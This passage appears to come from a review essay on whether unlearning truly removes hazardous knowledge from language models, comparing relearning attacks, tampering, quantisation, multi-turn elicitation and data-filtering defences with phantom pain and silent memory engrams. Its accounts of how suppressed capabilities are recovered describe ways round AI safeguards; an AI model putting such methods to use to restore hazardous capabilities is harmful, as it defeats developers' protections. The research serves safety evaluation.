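An accuracy of 35% would look like successful unlearning on an ordinary test, since a model that had never learned the birthdays could score 31.2%. Training on T then quickly raised accuracy to 83%, compared with 98% originally. Accuracy was almost the same, 82%, on birthdays that nobody had tried to remove. The remaining 15-point loss therefore probably comes from general damage done by the unlearning, not from erased facts.

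Of these experiments, this one most closely matches a block placed downstream of a source. The unlearning acts only between the stored facts and the output, much as the spinal block that Vaso and colleagues used acts between the ganglia and the spinal cord. An ordinary nerve block acts further out, so it is a poorer match if the ganglion is the source. Even the spinal block differs in that an anaesthetic wears off on its own, whereas the model did not give the birthdays again until someone retrained it.

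Deeb and Roger caution that hidden knowledge in ordinary models may not behave like knowledge they hid on purpose. Their attack can also miss information that survived, because if unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, restoring the facts in T might not restore those in V. A high score on V is therefore good evidence that information survived, but a low score is weaker evidence that it was removed.

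The method doesn't extend easily to skills either. To test whether a model has lost the ability to write software, a researcher would have to divide programming into parts such that practising some would not improve the others. Deeb and Roger excluded WMDP's skill-based questions for this reason. Much of what makes a model dangerous may be skill of this kind, and testing whether it has been removed still requires a comparison with a never-trained model.

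### Many attacks on the same models

How much of a capability comes back also depends on the attack. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested classifiers that had been fine-tuned until their accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class was zero. An existing relearning attack raised that accuracy to about 5% on average, while a new one raised it to about 32% (13% to 54% depending on the class). On TinyImageNet, another image dataset, the older attack did better, at about 48% compared with 38%. Trying only one of these attacks could have led someone to seriously underestimate what was recoverable.

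*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested 65 unlearned models with 11 attacks each. Five attacks changed only the input text. The other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The argument for tampering is that testers cannot try every possible input. There are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst answer testers find is only a lower limit on what the model could do. Engineers similarly test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use.

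All 65 models came from one version of Llama 3. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to its knowledge of hazardous biology, saved eight stages of each, and added one model that another team had published. They measured success with an unlearning score,

S = [(W₀ − W₁) − (G₀ − G₁)] / (W₀ − 0.25),

where W is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, G is a combined measure of general ability, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after unlearning. A model that has fallen to chance on the biology questions and lost nothing else scores 1, and the original model scores 0.

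The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the best version of five of the methods. Two of them, erasure of language memory (ELM) and representation rerouting, aim to disrupt the model's handling of hazardous text. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) is specifically meant to withstand fine-tuning.

| Model | Unlearning score | Biology accuracy | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack |
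|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

After tampering, a model treated with representation rerouting answered 66% of the questions correctly, nearly as many as the original model, even though the method looks almost perfect by the usual measures. Its unlearning score is close to the maximum, and no change to the input text raised the model's accuracy above 28%. Only TAR resisted tampering, but it lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12, leaving the model barely usable for anything else.

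Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. Within 16 training steps, it restored over 30 percentage points of accuracy to every model that had kept its general abilities. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best text attack. The UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. A developer can therefore fine-tune a model to get a cautious estimate of how badly it could behave under a future text attack.

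Che and colleagues also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the results of different attacks across models. They take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. It would fit with a weakness common to the models, such as knowledge that survives behind a thin layer of suppression.

But this study did not use independent facts as a safeguard. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, including papers from the forget set, so part of the gain could be new learning. Hidden knowledge more likely explains most of the recovery, because sixteen steps is very little training for learning to answer a broad set of biology questions. However, Che and colleagues did not run the same attacks on a model that had never learned the biology, so we can't tell how much of the recovery was relearning.

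### Why harmless text can undo unlearning

New learning is a poor explanation for a capability's return when the fine-tuning text doesn't contain the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. In Deeb and Roger's work, training on subjects such as chemistry restored a model's answers about business.

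The usual explanation was that a suppressed capability returns because the new training text covers a related topic. Results on the BLUR benchmark supported this, with recovery strongest after training on closely related text and weakest after training on unrelated text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues noticed that the related sets were often larger, so the models had received more training on them. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss its peak. When the researchers trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, the meaningless Latin filler "lorem ipsum" restored the capability about as well as text about Harry Potter.

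They suspected that sentence structure mattered more than topic, and tested this on TOFU. They made models forget ten of its invented authors, then checked whether the authors' full names came back. A typical question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer repeats those details and ends with the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions that asked for full names in the same form as the target questions, but about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences s₁ and s₂ were, the researchers used

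similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length. The set with the same form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

The set with the same form brought back more names after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. In one comparison, a model that had been through 50 steps of gradient ascent recovered no names when fine-tuned on the set about the same authors, however long the fine-tuning continued, even though those questions often include the authors' names. One example gives Al-Kuwaiti's name along with his birthplace. The model soon began to recover names when it was fine-tuned on the set about different people instead. Those questions couldn't have taught it any of the missing names, so the names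 must have come from its weights.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues traced the effect to the part of the answer that unlearning suppresses. They divided each answer into the specific name, which they call the keyword, and the standard wording around it, the template. They then calculated

loss ratio = L_template / L_keyword,

where each L is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in that part. A higher L means that the model finds the words less likely. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means that the template was becoming improbable faster than the name. A model that can no longer begin "The full name of the author is" never gets as far as the name. Fine-tuning on other people's names makes that opening probable again, and the old name can follow.

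This mechanism may also have contributed to Deeb and Roger's results, since their questions in T and V had the same format. That doesn't weaken their conclusion, because the shared format may have helped the model regain access to the facts in V but couldn't have taught it those facts.

The finding also suggests a remedy. Before unlearning, the researchers used another language model to paraphrase the forget set's questions in many ways, which reduced their average similarity to the fine-tuning questions to 0.22. The loss ratio then settled near 1, so unlearning was suppressing names and templates about equally. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, fine-tuning on the same-form questions no longer brought back any names. Unlearning with paraphrased questions also did less damage to the model's knowledge of the retained authors, although that knowledge remained poor.

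Paraphrasing prevented this way of recovering the names, but they could still be in the weights and accessible in some other way. TOFU's questions are also unusually uniform, so sentence structure may matter less when the forget set is a varied collection of documents. The result is still a problem for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because it can screen uploads for hazardous topics but can't realistically reject every harmless question that has the same form as a forgotten one.

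### Recovery without further training

Rounding a model's weights can also undo unlearning. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. Che and colleagues credit work published in 2025 with showing that unlearning can fail after quantisation. A likely reason is that unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and the company then rounds to one decimal place, the old and new values both become 0.5 and the change disappears. Rounding involves no training, so any capability that returns must already have been in the weights.

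Someone who can only exchange text with the model may still be able to get past the suppression. One way is to use multi-hop questions, like the earlier one about Charles I and the Great Fire, whose answers depend on the forgotten fact. Other ways are to rephrase or translate a question, or to continue the conversation after a wrong answer. Pan and Wang (2026) studied such conversations in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, using WMDP's multiple-choice questions and two open models, Llama 3 and Zephyr.

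In one test, the model was asked to reconsider its answer without being told whether it was right. The original Llama model did not improve, scoring 66.93% before and 65.51% after. A version unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 24.98% to 41.48%, and one unlearned with NPO plus training on a retain set rose from 25.37% to 52.79%. The request contained no information about the answers, so these gains are good evidence that knowledge remained. However, Zephyr unlearned with NPO alone stayed at about 25%.

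In another test, the researchers told the model when its first answer was wrong and prevented it from choosing that option again. This raises the score expected from guessing to 50%, because a model that guesses gets 25% right on the first attempt and a third of the rest on the second. The Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 75.65%.

On its second attempt at the questions it had first got wrong, that model chose correctly 67.54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is almost exactly the original model's score on the whole test. After gradient ascent, Zephyr scored 62.24% on the second attempt, compared with 62.84% originally. With its first choice removed, each unlearned model could apparently choose among the other options about as well as before. That could happen if unlearning had mainly taught the model to favour one letter whatever the question, and left its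 knowledge of the subject intact.

With RMU, by contrast, accuracy on second attempts was only slightly better than guessing, at 36.84% for Llama and 34.91% for Zephyr, and both models often repeated their first answer even after being told it was wrong. Pan and Wang suggest that this reflects rigid behaviour rather than deeper removal. Deeb and Roger's results support this interpretation, since further training overcame RMU's suppression.

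Pan and Wang also asked a WMDP question at the end of a longer conversation on other questions. Llama recovered some knowledge after every kind of conversation they tried, including one on an unrelated subject in a different format. Zephyr did so mainly after conversations in multiple-choice form. Because the simulated user corrected the model's mistakes, a conversation about hazardous biology might have taught it something relevant, but multiple-choice questions about sociology could not have. The effect of the sociology questions therefore suggests that familiar structure can help restore access even when no weights change.

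A much shorter cue was enough for a model that had forgotten skills by accident. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one group of skills after another. Each skill involved turning a user's request into an exact plan of software operations. Learning a new group soon made the model fail at the previous one, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. At one point it failed all 408 test requests for an earlier group. When the researchers added the name of the correct skill to each request, the model produced a completely correct plan for 69.85% of them.

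The name supplies part of the answer, because a correct plan has to identify the skill. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested the same names on the base model, which had never been trained on these plans. It identified the right skill in 92.65% of cases but produced no completely correct plans, so the unlearned model had retained something that the base model lacked.

The trained model may have retained less than a whole skill, however. In a separate comparison, the base model received the correct argument fields (the slots that each operation needs filled in) as well as the skill name, and got 70.10% of this group of requests right without any of the training. Much of what the trained model retained may therefore have been knowledge of which fields belong to which operation. A never-trained control is most useful when it receives several amounts of help, because this can show what kind of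 knowledge survived as well as whether any did.

This knowledge also faded with further training. When the earlier skills first became inaccessible, the model could still perform them almost as well as before if it was given the name. The researchers then continued training it on the new group, using three methods. Under two of them, the model's score when given the name fell to just under 60%, from about 77% in one case and 85% in the other. Under the third, it fell from 85.29% to zero.

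## Models that never learned the material

Training changes a model's weights in whatever way helps it predict its training text. If that text contains no virology papers, nothing pushes the weights to store what those papers contain, so a later block has nothing to hide. Some of the machinery may develop anyway, much as some people born without a limb still feel one. For example, a school biology textbook teaches a model what a virus is. Keeping material out of training therefore reduces the machinery but doesn't always eliminate it.

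### Removing whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the full data, and the others on data without the kind of biology that WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, covers.

The filter used a list of technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. It flagged any document that contained two or more of the terms. The strict version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a final stage that used more specialised text. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which rejected about half of them. Running the classifier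 took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model can score far above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which the model scores each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models performed at chance on the harder test, with no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology. On the multiple-choice test, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, the method called representation rerouting earlier.

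The ranking changed when the researchers tampered with the weights by fine-tuning each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology documents the filter was designed to exclude. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing post-training methods.

When fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, the models with circuit breaking soon recovered their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. General Wikipedia articles can weaken suppression but teach little about dangerous virology, so this result is better evidence that the filtered models had no such knowledge to recover.

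Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone able to search for the right passage might not need the model's help.

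The researchers also trained models on false biology, expecting this to add protection. It had no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

### Removing individual words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A document filter would have to discard a lot of harmless English to remove every such phrase, so they filtered individual tokens instead.

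Their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features, and found 600 that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases like "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a small classifier that could process the entire training set with little compute.

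Ordinary training minimises the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token from the ones before. Token filtering changes this to

L(θ) = −Σ_t m_t · log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where m_t is 0 if token x_t is medical and 1 if it isn't. A medical token then contributes nothing to the loss, although the model still reads it when predicting later words. Rathi and Radford call this loss masking. In their stricter version, removal, a blank marker also replaces the token, so the model never reads it.

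With token removal, the largest model predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects. When asked common health questions, they gave fluent but nonsensical answers, including one that described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

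A model that already knows English and biology can learn medicine much faster than a new one, so an attacker doesn't need 7,000 times the computation to undo the filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Compared with a model treated with RMU, the largest model needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after removal. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once. The filtered models improved gradually, as we would expect if they were learning the subject for the first time.

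The filtered models could still recognise medicine. A linear probe on their internal representations separated medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on the unfiltered model, though it was worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Recognising a topic takes little knowledge of it, as with the membership probes discussed earlier, but it is useful to developers. After training to refuse health questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. The document-filtered model had trouble distinguishing health questions from others and refused both.

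### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro could still hack

Removing data had a much smaller effect on a far larger model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

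Part of the explanation may be that the cuts came late. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Moonshot removed both, but Kimi, its website for the model, describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training, so the removal couldn't take away what K3 had already learned.

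But what K3 already knew can't be the whole explanation, since the released model scored nearly 48 points higher than K3 despite the cuts. Most of that gain probably came from better general programming ability. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company kept the model's general coding skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same abilities as fixing one, such as following what the code does and testing it with unusual input. A filter that removed everything useful for hacking would therefore remove much of the model's programming ability too.

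The test also required little recall. According to Maier, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The biology questions that came with an abstract were similar, and filtering didn't help there either. One comparison between two versions can't show how much each explanation contributed.

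### Training against the material from the start

Filters miss some material, and a model can learn a subject from whatever remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to counteract this learning during training, again with medicine as the stand-in.

Their procedure starts with a classifier that ranks the training documents by medical content. They remove the most medical documents until 20% of all tokens are gone, and set aside the top quarter of what they removed for use in suppression. The model then trains normally on the remaining 80%. In simplified form, each step changes the weights by

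θ ← θ − η · ∇ℓ(retained text),

where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is the direction that would increase it fastest, and η is the size of the step. After every 50 of these steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the medical documents they set aside,

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(medical text),

which makes those documents harder to predict. The multiplier c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. Ordinary training then continues from the altered weights until the next suppression step.

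Gradient ascent usually ruins a finished model. Here, normal training follows each suppression step, and Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this training keeps the model's predictions on other subjects useful. When they compared seven suppression losses on a small model, plain gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability.

The software that carries out these updates, called an optimiser, keeps a record of recent gradients and uses it to shape the next update. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for training and suppression. Sharing one record made the suppression look much stronger. In a model with 224 million weights, it raised the loss on medical papers by 25.23, compared with 8.11 for separate records. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model with separate records took longer to restore. Sharing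 a record also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology.

To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on papers from the medical database PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering plus RMU | DETER |
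|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering and 9 times as much as token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already undergone document filtering, so the increase from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens is what RMU added to filtering. It doesn't show that RMU alone is more durable than filtering, and Rathi and Radford found filtering more durable when they compared the two.

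Loss on medical papers is also only a proxy for medical capability, because it averages over every word, including the stock phrases of scientific writing. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning the style. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models well past the point where the losses matched, and tested them on medical questions. At the end, DETER still did better than document filtering, but its advantage over token filtering had disappeared.

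The proxy may also help explain an apparent conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted around 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's study was undone after 100,000. O'Brien and colleagues tested specialised questions that require particular facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi stopped as soon as a much smaller model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one. The second target is probably much easier to reach. Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only 0.010% of what the model had trained on, perhaps the text of a few hundred research papers.

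### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering and DETER have to be part of a model's original training. For a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose unlearning it first and then copying its behaviour into a new model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. It usually minimises

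KL = Σ_y P_teacher(y) · log[P_teacher(y) / P_student(y)],

summed over every possible next token y. The result is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

In their most revealing experiment, the researchers trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English alone. They then distilled the reference model into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the reference model almost perfectly, so neither showed any more Korean than a model that had never seen the language. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student built from the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the reference model did.

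The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, and differed only in their starting weights, so the quick recovery must have come from something in the old weights that matching the teacher's outputs had not removed. The same pattern appeared in an arithmetic experiment in which the models were supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A perfect teacher isn't available in practice, since anyone who had one could use it directly. Lee and colleagues therefore made the original model unlearn Korean by ordinary methods, then distilled it into a student that started from random weights. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a reference model never trained on Korean.

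A student model can lack knowledge that its teacher only suppresses, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and has no access to its weights. The teacher's weights may still contain Korean, but if the suppression is good, its outputs carry almost no information about the language. The student also has no earlier knowledge of Korean to recover.

However, the student can learn anything that leaks into the teacher's outputs, so the teacher's suppression has to be thorough. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher still scored 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was meant to forget, and only 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep. A method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain about forgotten material did better on both, at 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning, which Lee and colleagues attribute to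 this poorer starting point.

Training a whole new student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. Their method, called UNDO, starts the student at

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computation.

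Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, with a model of two billion weights, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered accuracy on the general exam MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, because they were able to distil on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training had used.

### Cost and precision

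Filtering adds little compute for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. DETER adds one step to every 50, or about 2%. But a developer who discovers a new hazard after training would have to retrain the model from scratch to filter it out. UNDO can start from the existing model and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, but when it works best, it uses nearly as much compute as retraining.

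A method is more precise if it removes less neighbouring knowledge for the same effect on its target. At the largest size in Glarou and Jaggi's study, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.44 after document filtering and by 1.01 after token filtering. Token filtering also had more than twice the effect on medical questions, so the larger rise in biology doesn't contradict the claim that filtering tokens is more precise. For each point of added loss in medicine, the loss in biology rose by 0.35 points with document filtering, 0.33 with token filtering, 0.24 with RMU on top of filtering, and 0.14 with DETER. By this measure RMU is more precise than either kind of filtering, though fine-tuning soon reverses most of its added effect.

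These ratios come from one classifier and one pair of subjects. Medicine is easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from programming, and a better classifier would not have solved Moonshot's problem.

### Slow learning and missing knowledge

Fast relearning is hard to interpret without a never-trained control, and slow learning is also ambiguous. The model may have no knowledge of the subject, or its weights may be in a state that makes the subject unusually hard to learn. TAR, the tamper-resistant method discussed earlier, aims to create such a state in models that have already learned the material. If it works, it protects against fine-tuning without removing the knowledge.

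Different kinds of fine-tuning can help distinguish missing knowledge from difficulty in learning it. Lee and colleagues' student with random weights started with no knowledge of Korean and learned it at the same rate as the reference, so missing knowledge is enough to explain its resistance. The models in *Deep Ignorance* did not improve after training on Wikipedia text, which also suggests that the knowledge was missing. Their resistance to training on the biology documents shows how hard they were to teach.

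DETER is harder to interpret, because its models resisted fine-tuning for longer than models trained without the same documents. Filtering misses some medical text, so DETER may have removed what the filtered models learned from that text, or it may have made the weights harder to train on medicine. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the internal representations, and they leave to future work the question of whether the methods differ in how much medical knowledge remains or in how the model organises it.

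## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The table matches the parts of the two cases.

| Part | Phantom pain | Unlearned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Anaesthetic around a nerve in the limb | A change to the weights, or a filter |
| Suspected source | Ganglion, spinal cord or brain | Weights that still hold the knowledge |
| Pathway | Nerve, spinal cord, brain, patient's report | Prompt, layers, model's answer |
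| Observed sign | The pain continues | The answers stop |
| Test for a source beyond the intervention | A block at the ganglion or in the spinal canal | Probes, relearning tests and other re-elicitation |

The two interventions have opposite observable effects because they act on different sides of the source. A nerve block in the leg acts before the suspected source of the pain, so the pain continues. Suppression in a language model acts between the stored knowledge and the answer, so the answers stop even though the knowledge remains.

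A nerve block that relieves pain, such as the spinal block Vaso and colleagues gave, is therefore a better medical match for a suppressed capability. While the block lasted, a doctor who relied on the patients' reports could have concluded that the source of the pain was gone, when the drug had only stopped its signals or kept them from reaching the spinal cord.

### What carries over

Intervening at one point on a pathway gives no information about the parts it doesn't affect. When a nerve block fails to relieve phantom pain, the pain could still have several sources. Similarly, clearing a fact from a model's last few layers doesn't show that the earlier layers have lost it.

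Blocking signals at different points can help locate their source. *Rethinking the causes of pain in herpes zoster and postherpetic neuralgia* applies this reasoning to shingles and the long-lasting pain that can follow it. In most patients, numbing the skin or the nerve seems to relieve the pain, which suggests that the signals start further out than the ganglion, even though that is where the infection starts. In a minority the pain persists, so the source may differ between patients with the same disease.

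Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a model by intervening at one layer after another. Unlike doctors, they can copy the model and repeat the test as often as they like.

### Differences that affect the inference

Phantom pain arises spontaneously, so patients provide evidence that its source is active without anyone having to test for it. A residual capability appears only if someone finds a way to elicit it, and a tester may miss it just by asking the wrong questions. Doctors do sometimes trigger phantom pain, however. Vaso and colleagues report that it flared up in two patients while the needle was going in beside the ganglion, much as it can when someone taps a neuroma. These reactions are closer than spontaneous pain to what happens when a tester elicits a capability after unlearning.

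Pain also depends on what nerve cells are doing at the time. *K+ Channels in Primary Afferents and Their Role in Nerve Injury-Induced Pain*, a review, attributes much of the pain after nerve injury to damaged nerves that fire spontaneously. If the firing stops, the pain stops too, and only a tendency for it to start again remains. A capability is more like that tendency than like the pain, because it exists in the weights even when the model is answering unrelated questions or isn't running.

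A nerve block relieves pain by stopping signals before they reach the spinal cord. An output filter acts on an answer the model has already produced, so it is closer to asking a patient not to report pain. Refusal training is like coaching the patient to say that nothing hurts. Gated redirection is the closest of these methods to a nerve block, but even it acts between a question and its answer.

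Ilfeld and colleagues note that phantom pain returns when a single injection of anaesthetic wears off after a few hours. Nothing in those hours could have created a new source of pain, so the return is good evidence that the old source survived. A change to a model's weights, by contrast, lasts until someone changes them again, and the training that brings a capability back may also teach it afresh.

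The ganglion results are a bigger problem because they cast doubt on whether central circuits store phantom pain at all. NOI Group, which teaches clinicians about pain, quotes Vaso and colleagues' argument that blocks at the ganglion and in the spinal canal would have failed if the impulses had started in the cortex, but objects to dividing the peripheral and central nervous systems so sharply. According to the science magazine Nautilus, Vaso and colleagues accept that the brain takes part in the conscious perception of pain, but they attribute the "raw feel" of the phantom to the peripheral nerves.

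Phantom pain may depend on a continuing signal that the brain turns into pain. If so, the pain would stop without the signal, much as a model that answers a biology question from an abstract in its prompt, without having stored the answer, could not answer it without the abstract. A residual capability needs no such input, so phantom pain would be a poor analogy for it.

### Memories that light can bring back

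Memory research offers a closer match. In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that an engram, the physical trace a memory leaves in the brain, can survive in mice that no longer seem to remember. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2017) extended this work with the same method.

They altered mice so that cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in this kind of memory, would make a light-sensitive protein if they were active during learning. The mice then received foot shocks in a particular chamber. Immediately afterwards, some received saline and others received anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins and disrupts the formation of lasting memories.

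When the mice returned to the chamber the next day, those given anisomycin froze in fear significantly less than those given saline. The researchers then moved the mice to a different chamber and shone blue light on the labelled cells, and both groups froze. Eight days after training, the light still made the mice freeze, but the original chamber didn't trigger normal fear in the anisomycin group.

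The light had to be strong enough, as only the saline mice froze at 25% laser power, but both groups froze at 50%. Unlearned models can behave similarly, since fine-tuning often recovered knowledge that Che and colleagues couldn't reach by changing the input text. Roy and colleagues also restored ordinary recall by making the labelled cells produce more of an enzyme called PAK1. This increased the number of spines, the small outgrowths where these cells receive signals, and the original chamber could then trigger the memory again. Silent engrams, unlike phantom pain, therefore give reason to expect that a small repair may make a capability available to ordinary prompts, as brief fine-tuning does.

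The researchers also used a toxin to disable connections on either side of the labelled cells. Saline mice froze less in the original chamber without the incoming connections, but light still brought the memory back. Disabling the outgoing connections stopped light from working, yet saline mice still remembered the original chamber normally, probably because the signals could take another route. Direct stimulation had therefore failed in animals whose memory was intact. An attempt to elicit a model's knowledge by intervening at one layer could fail for the same reason.

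Memories can become silent without a drug. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports on adult mice that had forgotten shocks they received at 17 days old. At 63 days, shining light on the cells labelled in infancy made the mice freeze. Mice with as many labelled cells but no shocks in infancy did not freeze, so they served the same purpose as a reference model never trained on the material to be unlearned.

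Some researchers question how much the experiments prove. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) point out that anisomycin may not have stopped protein production completely, and that connections elsewhere in the memory circuit may have escaped it. An incomplete nerve block raises a similar doubt. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, cautions that light also changes the activity of nearby cells outside the engram, so the engram may not be the only cause of the recovery.

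Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Commentary: Rehebbilitating Memory*, a reply to a review that Tonegawa co-wrote, agree that the memory survives but disagree with Tonegawa's group about why the animals can't retrieve it. Tonegawa's group attributes this to connections that failed to strengthen after learning. But another dose of the amnesic drug shortly before a test can bring the memory back, even though those connections never strengthened. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio suggest that the drugged state becomes part of the memory, and that the animal has to return to that state to remember. If so, the right context might also restore an unlearned capability without any change to the weights. Multiple-choice conversations about sociology restored one this way in one of Pan and Wang's models.

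The review *Engram neurons* describes experiments that offer a different parallel for RMU. Stimulating cells outside the engram during recall caused forgetting, often without reducing the engram's own activity. RMU may similarly overwhelm a model's representations while leaving the facts in place.

Silent engrams are also an imperfect match. Roy and colleagues labelled the cells while the memory was forming, whereas developers rarely know which weights store a fact. They also gave the drug just after learning, while unlearning usually comes long after training. Freezing is a crude measure because it shows that a mouse is afraid but not how much it remembers, and a dangerous capability may depend on details.

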